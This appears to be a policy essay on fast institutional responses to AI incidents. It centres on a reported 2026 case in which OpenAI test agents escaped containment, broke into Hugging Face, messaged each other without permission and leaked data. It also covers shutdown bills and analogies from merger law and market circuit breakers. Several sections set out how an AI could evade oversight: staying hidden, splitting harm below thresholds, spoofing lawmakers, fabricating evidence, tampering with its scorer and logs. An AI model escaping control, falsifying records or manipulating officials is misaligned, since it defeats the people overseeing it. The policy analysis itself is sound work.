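### Sixty-two days after an AI broke in

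The closest thing to a test with AI came in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The AI agents escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were looking for the answers to their evaluation. They weren't trying to control an institution, so we can learn little about capture from the incident. But its dates do show how long people took to notice a fast AI and how long authorities took to respond.

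| Date in 2026 | Days from the start of the intrusion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | 59 before | An agent leaves the first message for other agents, without permission |
| Late May | About six weeks before | OpenAI staff notice messages and forbidden internet access |
| July 10 to 12 | 0 to 2 | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| July 16 | 6 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, source unknown |
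| July 19 | 9 | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | 10 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | 11 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| July 23 | 13 | Members of Congress introduce two bills |
| August 3 | 24 | A coalition of 15 states demands answers |
| August 10 | 31 | California legislators hold a hearing |
| August 24 | 45 | Alabama issues a subpoena |
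| August 26 | 47 | OpenAI publishes its full report |
| September 10 | 62 | A US senator opens an investigation |
| October 1 | 83 | The senator's deadline for OpenAI's answers |

Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected it with the help of AI, removed the intruder and reported the incident to law enforcement. Its staff then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. Among other improvements, the company later set up an alert that reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

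OpenAI was slower, issuing its alert three days after Hugging Face had published its account. Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, counts two months between the first sign and the detection.

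In late May, staff saw some of what the agents were doing, but the people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what it meant. They repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents were communicating again. If detection requires someone to assess the alarm, OpenAI didn't detect the activity until July 19.

No government body helped stop the intrusion, which ended before any agency, court or legislature could have known whom to order to stop. Hugging Face reversed most of the damage by replacing the stolen credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. It could not undo the exposure of some private test data that agents had copied into a public dataset, because nobody can be sure who downloaded it.

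### What officials could do once they knew

OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented when it disclosed its part on July 21, though it arguably had no legal duty to disclose anything. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. The definition of that term, which New York and Illinois also use, has four categories, three of which require actual harm such as injury or death (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion may have met some of these conditions but doubt that it met all of them.

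California's officials agreed. At the August hearing, one from the emergency office said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports. State senator Scott Wiener believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, after critics including eight members of Congress called the concerns behind it hypothetical. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047. After the hack, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

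A reporting duty would have helped only if it had applied to the early signs. If a 15-day deadline had started with OpenAI's alert on July 19, California would have heard by August 3, three weeks after the break-in. If it had started with the observation in late May, the state would have heard by about mid-June, almost a month before the break-in. But a law that requires companies to report every odd thing an agent does would send the emergency office so many reports that the one from May might not have stood out.

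Officials with existing powers used them within weeks. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced the letter from 15 states less than two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The Alabama Attorney General (2026), who had joined the letter, issued a subpoena three weeks later, which a company can't simply ignore. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation.

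Requests without legal force produced less. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records "to little avail". Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, gained access to OpenAI on the company's terms and published their findings in August. They looked at the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out the late May observation, and agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

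In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions as head of a subcommittee on disaster management. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models. WGAU's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports both requests and adds that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have failed in Congress over the years.

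New legislation began quickly and then slowed down. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026) announced a bipartisan bill on emergency shutdowns two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on federal oversight, was introduced the same day but was still in committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One lawmaker was pressing for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing models during testing (Defense One, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill probably lacked such rules because its sponsors had drafted most of it before the incident. By September, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the chance of any AI safety law passing before the November election might be remote.

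Waiting had some merit. The two bills came five weeks before OpenAI published its full report, so their sponsors knew little about what had gone wrong. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. If Congress had passed a law in three days, as the British Parliament did in 2014, it would have relied largely on OpenAI's first account.

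### A fast vote to go slower

The European Union already had a general AI law by then, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Its rules apply in stages so that companies and regulators can prepare. Most duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets public benefits, were due to apply from August 2, 2026.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026, less than six months later, which is fast for an EU law. The deal moved the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

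So the EU can legislate quickly when its institutions agree and have a deadline. Here the deadline was August 2, after which companies would have had to obey rules they had no agreed way of meeting. No comparable date forces legislators to finish a new safeguard. If they miss their target, the status quo continues, and only the people the safeguard would have protected are worse off.

The postponement didn't affect the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. That power was still due to begin in August 2026, a few weeks too late for the Hugging Face intrusion. Arnold and Llerena expected the EU's AI Office to start receiving information about such incidents well before most American authorities would. They also point out that the act lets the office share confidential information with other countries by agreement.

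### What made the fast responses possible

In Seoul, everyone could see the soldiers, and the Assembly faced a yes-or-no decision that it already had the power to make. The American judges who blocked executive orders within days were in much the same position. They had a published order, a plaintiff asking them to stop it, and an established power to do so. Romania's court also had the power to act and a simple choice, but it relied on intelligence reports for its account of the event, and its decision has been in dispute ever since.

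The Hugging Face incident became known only when the two companies announced it. Officials then had to work out whether the problem was OpenAI's security, its training methods, the test or the law, each of which had a different remedy. The attorneys general moved first because they could already investigate companies, while Congress would have had to create new powers.

Governments can prepare to act fast by delegating power in advance. In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, calls the choice between speed and democracy a false one. Enow suggests that legislatures set broad limits and let standing expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. Legislatures would then vote before a crisis, when they have more time to deliberate. But this would also create small bodies with wide powers, which are attractive targets for capture.

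### What a hidden AI could take away

Emergency powers are no use against an event that nobody has reported, and a court can't issue an urgent order until somebody knows enough to sue. An AI that wanted to avoid a fast response would therefore do best to go unnoticed, which may not be difficult and could even happen by accident. According to Mission Local, Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German website in May. The public had not known about it for about four months.

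An AI could also avoid presenting anyone with a single decision to reverse. South Korea's National Assembly could end martial law with one vote because President Yoon had declared it in one speech. If an AI gained the same influence through 500 small changes to software, contracts and staffing in 30 ministries, there would be no single measure to vote down. An assembly could still demand an inquiry, but that would take longer than a vote.

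Harm can stay below legal thresholds in a similar way. If a law covers only single incidents that cause more than a billion dollars in damage, an AI could cause 200 incidents of $10 million each, $2 billion in all, without triggering it. Agents that many companies run separately could produce the same pattern without planning it, and each company would see only its own share of the damage.

The body that has the power to act is harder to remove because it exists before the AI acts, but it may be possible to keep it from acting in time. The vote in Seoul had 39 more members than it needed. If false messages had persuaded 40 of them that the session had moved or that voting was over, the vote would have failed without soldiers using force. An institution that may have to meet at short notice therefore needs a way to call its members that an outsider can't imitate.

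An attacker can also exploit a fast procedure. Romania's judges had two days between the release of the intelligence documents and their ruling in 2024. An AI that preferred a different election result could fabricate signs that foreign interference had helped the winner, and let the authorities find them just before a deadline. The judges would then have to make the same choice as in 2024 using fabricated evidence.

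## Rules that make fast action wait or make the response automatic

If an AI can finish before any court can act, a safeguard has to be in place beforehand. The law can make the fast party wait, or it can set a response that starts automatically. In the timing test, a wait postpones the point of no return, and an automatic response shortens the time an authority needs to act.

Both kinds of rule fit the proposal that institutions should be slow to grant power and fast to suspend it. Suppose a benefits agency needs a public hearing and a 90-day trial before it lets an AI system decide claims, but any of several officials can switch the system off for a week. Switching it off by mistake delays some payments by a week, whereas an agency that adopts the wrong system might need years to get rid of it.

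The proposal doesn't work for every kind of suspension. The Trump administration suspended thousands of USAID employees by putting them on leave, and the agency was gone within months. An AI trying to weaken an institution would benefit from a quick way to suspend its inspectors or safety rules. So the fast power should apply only to those who have newly gained control of something, and it should lapse soon unless a slower body renews it.

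Older laws already use waits and automatic responses, and lawmakers adopted most of them after slower methods had failed.

### Mergers that have to wait

El Paso Natural Gas was once the only company supplying gas to California. Pacific Northwest Pipeline had spare gas and wanted to sell it there, so El Paso bought the company. The Justice Department sued. According to Baer (1996), then head of the competition bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Supreme Court ordered El Paso after seven years to give up Pacific Northwest "without delay", and El Paso took another ten years to do it. By one estimate, El Paso earned $10 million a year from the purchase, or about $170 million over the 17 years it kept the company.

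El Paso was an extreme case of a common problem. Companies could complete a "midnight merger" before the government heard about it, and then had good reason to prolong the lawsuit. Between 1956 and 1971 the government challenged 167 mergers but asked for a preliminary injunction in only 50 cases. It won about 90 percent of its merger cases in roughly that period. Yet the economist Kenneth Elzinga judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90 percent of the cases he studied, and three of the four he judged successful involved mergers the government had stopped before they closed. By the time a court ruled on a completed merger, the buyer had usually combined the two companies' equipment and moved or dismissed the staff. The Department of Justice says that undoing a completed merger is often difficult, if not impossible.

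In 1969 the FTC began requiring companies to report planned mergers, but it had no power to make them wait. Companies could report a deal and then close it before the FTC finished investigating.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the government and then wait, usually for 30 days, before completing it. If officials ask for more information, the extended waiting period doesn't start until the companies have largely supplied it. Before the Act, a buyer could earn more months of profit by answering slowly, but now it delays its own deal by doing so.

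Baer compares El Paso with a similar case from 1995, in which Questar, the only company transporting gas to Salt Lake City, wanted to acquire half of a pipeline that might have competed with it. The FTC investigated before the deal closed and decided to seek an injunction, and the companies abandoned the deal. The process took months. Baer was praising his own agency's program, but *Review of Consummated Mergers* (2020) also says that before the act, almost all US merger review came after the merger.

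If the government does nothing during the waiting period, the companies may merge when it ends. The wait therefore protects nobody if officials have no time to read the notices, and the number they received rose from 861 in fiscal year 1979 to 3,087 in 1996.

A similar wait could help before an agency hands its work to an AI system, because an auditor or judge could review the contract while the staff who know how to do the work still work at the agency.

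### A crash that took minutes

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by about 9 percent, most of it within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss, all in about 36 minutes. According to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, regulators issued preliminary findings on May 18 and final ones on September 30, almost five months after the crash.

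After the crash of 1987, US exchanges introduced *circuit breakers*, rules that halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. These applied to the market as a whole, and the lowest threshold was a 10 percent fall, which the 2010 flash crash never reached. But software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in a major stock-index contract for five seconds, and the exchange says this gave buyers time to return.

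During the crash, some sellers got as little as a penny a share, because dealers who didn't want to trade had left token offers to buy at that price in the system. After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel trades at prices more than 60 percent away from their level at 2:40 that afternoon, so someone who had sold at 55 percent below that level got nothing back. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the cancellations covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, but many others at very low prices stood.

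The exchanges chose that cutoff after the crash, and uncertainty about which trades they would cancel may have made the crash worse. Many firms' trading programs had shut down automatically. FOW reports that when the firms considered what to do next, one worry was that exchanges might later cancel their trades. A firm that buys during a crash and sells elsewhere can lose heavily if an exchange cancels only the purchase.

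New rules took effect before the final report came out. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. A second change set out in advance how far from a reference price a trade had to be before exchanges would cancel it (Federal Register, 2010). In 2013 the exchanges replaced the pauses with moving price limits. For most of the day, nobody can trade a large company's shares more than about 5 percent above or below their recent average price. If the market stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

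Regulators could introduce the pauses so soon because a circuit breaker doesn't depend on knowing why prices are falling. That would be useful against a fast AI. OpenAI needed weeks to understand what its agents were doing before they broke into Hugging Face, but a rule that cut off any test agent on its first contact with the open internet would not have required that understanding.

### Why Knight Capital's losses stood

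Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, updated its software in the summer of 2012. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old program, which an earlier change had disconnected from the counter that tracked when an order was complete. On August 1, the program kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that were already filled. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

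Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Managers saw the total growing on a screen that didn't display the limit. By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit.

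Knight wanted exchanges to cancel many of the trades, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) held to the rules written after 2010, according to Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). Under those rules, cancellation depended only on price. A trade in a share worth $25 or less, for example, could be cancelled only if it was at least 10 percent away from the reference price, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Most of Knight's trades were probably too close to the reference price to qualify. The SEC found that in 37 of 154 stocks, Knight did more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, also saw no good reason to spread the cost of Knight's mistake across the market.

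Schapiro did, however, credit the new circuit breakers with halting some of the affected stocks, in a statement summarized by the law firm CMS (2012). They could do little for Knight itself, because they responded only to prices and Knight's problem was the number of shares it was buying and selling.

Since July 2011, an SEC rule had required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits. Knight broke the rule for more than a year, and the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement 14 months after the losses. A rule requiring an automatic stop therefore still depends on someone checking that companies install it.

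### A ban that starts if the agency is late

A statute can also set an automatic response to an agency's delay. In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 18 months to write its main rules on hazardous waste, and the agency took more than three years. Meanwhile, companies could keep burying the waste.

A 1984 law changed what would happen if the EPA was late again. It set a series of deadlines for the agency to decide how companies had to treat each group of wastes before putting them in the ground. Missing some of the early deadlines brought only partial restrictions. But after the last deadline, in May 1990, nobody could put a listed waste in the ground unless the EPA had set a treatment standard for it. Lawyers call such a provision a hammer. The EPA finished its last large set of standards as that deadline arrived.

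A hammer changes the result of a missed deadline from no rule to a strict one. Suppose that on a scale of strictness, no rule is at 0, the hammer's rule is at 10, the agency is considering a rule at 6, and a company prefers 2. Without the hammer, the company gains from delay, because 0 is closer to 2 than 6 is. With it, the company wants the agency to finish the rule at 6 to avoid the one at 10, so its lobbyists have a reason to help the agency meet the deadline or to ask Congress to move it.

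Legislatures usually avoid the hammer by moving the deadline, as the EU did when it postponed its duties for high-risk AI a few months before they were due to apply. The hammer at least forces the legislature to vote for the delay in public, whereas without it an agency could let the date pass. But it also encourages hasty rules, because an agency facing a ban that would close factories may accept a weak standard if it has no time to write a better one.

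### The improvised shutdown of June 2026

The US government has already had two AI models taken offline without a law written for the purpose. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to keep all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department issued the order under export controls, which normally govern what companies may sell abroad. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

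Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objects that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards, and replied that other public models could do the same things without a workaround. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear statutory process. Fortune (2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls at the end of June.

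Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, argues that the episode shows the need for a new law. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) writes that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and that the government had no defined thresholds and no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced such a bill in July. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require large AI companies to maintain the ability to cut off users and shut down their systems. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that cost over $100 million in computing power to develop.

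The secretary of homeland security could order a company to act after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident is covered if an AI sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides what it is doing from monitors, escapes its developer's control, or unintentionally causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

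The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the incident didn't count. The government could reply that the agents had left the test. The text is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so the drafters could hardly have had the incident in mind.

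The maximum fine for disobeying an order is $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue was about $55 million a day in early 2026, so a company of that size could pay the fine and keep most of its revenue. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably matter more than the fine.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before newly elected members take their seats in January.

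### The other proposals of 2026

In November, California published recommendations from outside experts and state officials. Under them, the state would set safety standards, require independent checks at every stage of a model's development and use, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations go well beyond California's approach a year earlier. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that one version of SB 53 asked developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, while SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed, would have required them to have that ability.

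*Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a bill before Congress from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would have government-chosen testers check models before release or broad internal use. Another proposal before Congress, from Senator Mark Kelly, would give technical and security agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each. Kornbluh also wants Congress to create an expert AI agency with firm deadlines, and default rules that take effect if the agency misses them, as in the hazardous waste law.

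| Proposal | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Makes developers report critical safety incidents | Law |
| SB 813, California | Sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI | Law |
| AB 1405, California | Creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for them | Law |
| California's November recommendations | Shutdown orders, continuous outside oversight, a cap on self-improvement | Recommendations only |
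| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown ability and federal shutdown orders | Bill |
| Beyer and Jacobs | Checks before release or broad internal use | Bill |
| Kelly | Hazard levels within six months | Proposal |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban on recursive self-improvement | Bill |
| Kornbluh | Default rules if an AI agency misses its deadlines | A commentator's proposal |

No American law yet makes a developer wait for outside approval before releasing a model, or gives officials a shutdown power designed for AI. The two new California laws mostly prepare the people who would do the checking.

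A check before release works like a merger waiting period and would catch some dangers early. It might not have stopped the Hugging Face intrusion, because the agents escaped during the company's own testing. Continuous auditing would be more likely to stop such an intrusion, if the auditors can see the tests and interrupt them.

### Giving an outsider the power to stop

*Who Can Say No?* proposes that, before any new law exists, each AI company admit a team of supervisors who could halt any action on a short, published list, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a closed environment. All the companies would pay into a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisors, and a company's chief executive could not dismiss the person who held the power to halt these actions.

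For each new generation of models, the companies would also publish how long it took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. If a model took four months to build and six to check, the next one could be finished before reviewers had finished checking the last. The paper treats a widening gap between the two times as a warning, not proof of danger, because the length of a review doesn't determine its quality. It therefore proposes that each company announce in advance which checks it must complete before taking the next step.

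A smaller suggestion, similar to the hazardous waste hammer, is to give every AI agent a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, after which it would stop unless somebody renewed it. In a survey for a company that sells control tools, 82 percent of organizations had found agents running that nobody had approved, though the paper calls the survey rough. An expiry rule would eventually stop an agent that everyone had forgotten.

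A company could publish its numbers right away, but giving an outsider the power to stop training or release requires a contract. The paper acknowledges that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a company could withdraw or move the work abroad when a stop would harm it most. It proposes that the stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, as many treaties do. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

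The power to stop something also doesn't help if officials are afraid to use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### When the emergency power is the danger

A government that can switch off an AI company's products within hours can use that power to punish the company. Lieu's bill requires a finding that a listed incident has occurred before the government can shut down AI technology, so Charles (2026) overstates the risk in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* by objecting that the government could do so on a whim. But the secretary makes that finding, consults only other members of the executive branch, and also decides the first appeal. The administration that issued the June 12 order was already in court with Anthropic over the supply chain label, which gives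 people reason to question its motive even if the security concern was real.

The bill also sets no expiry date for an order. Machiavelli would have objected, since he approved of Rome's emergency office only because it was temporary. A typical federal appeal takes about ten months, so an unjustified order could do lasting damage before judges ruled on it. *Who Can Say No?* suggests a better design, in which an emergency stop expires quickly unless an independent body extends it. A regulator acting in good faith loses little under this rule, because it can collect evidence for an extension before the stop expires.

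An AI might also want this power used. If it could convince officials that the system monitoring it, or a rival, was out of control, the government would remove that system for it.

### False alarms and deliberate ones

Automatic rules can go off when they shouldn't. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 percent fall. It closed them on the first trading day and again on the fourth, when trading had lasted less than half an hour. Regulators dropped the rule that evening. Many observers thought it had made the falls worse by making traders hurry to sell before the market shut.

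When emergencies are rare, most automatic stops can be false alarms. If a monitor checks 10,000 AI agents every day and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it will raise ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If only one real emergency happens that year, nearly every stop will be a mistake. That may be acceptable if a stop lasts five seconds, as it did in Chicago. If it takes a hospital's scheduling system offline for two weeks, the staff will soon find a way to disable the monitor. Automatic stops therefore work best when they are short and mild, with people deciding whether to go further. Under Lieu's bill, the department would similarly consider slowing a system down, or switching its users to a backup, before shutting it off.

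An attacker can also set off a trigger on purpose. A company that preferred the default rule to the one an agency was writing could flood the agency with AI-written comments until it missed its deadline. Or an AI could keep a trigger from going off by tampering with its inputs. According to *Who Can Say No?*, agents in OpenAI's tests altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. An automatic stop that relied on those logs might never have gone off. The paper recommends having a separate system record what an agent does, and says that fixed rules shift human judgment to whoever defines and checks the trigger.

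### Those who never give notice

A waiting period binds only those who give notice of what they plan to do. Even the merger law has this gap, because smaller deals don't have to be reported. *Review of Consummated Mergers* describes how the agencies still investigate some of these deals after they close, with the old difficulties of splitting up a combined company. A buyer might also stay below the reporting threshold by making several small purchases instead of a large one.

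Large companies file merger notices partly because mergers are hard to hide. The buyer wants legal ownership, lenders and shareholders want to see the papers, and a court can still fine the company afterward. An AI could gradually take over drafting an agency's decisions without legal ownership, lenders or shareholders, and there may be no particular day when notice was due. If anyone can download the model, there may also be no company where a supervisor could work on site.

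A wait is harder to evade if it applies to something the AI can't do without. A bank can hold a transfer for a day whether or not the sender has told a regulator about it, and a land registry can refuse to record a sale until the waiting period has ended. *Who Can Say No?* similarly suggests that investors, insurers and providers of computing power should deal only with AI companies that accept supervision. An AI that needed to rent computers would then be subject to the rule whether or not it announced itself. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't rent anything, because they had obtained credentials to someone else's machines.
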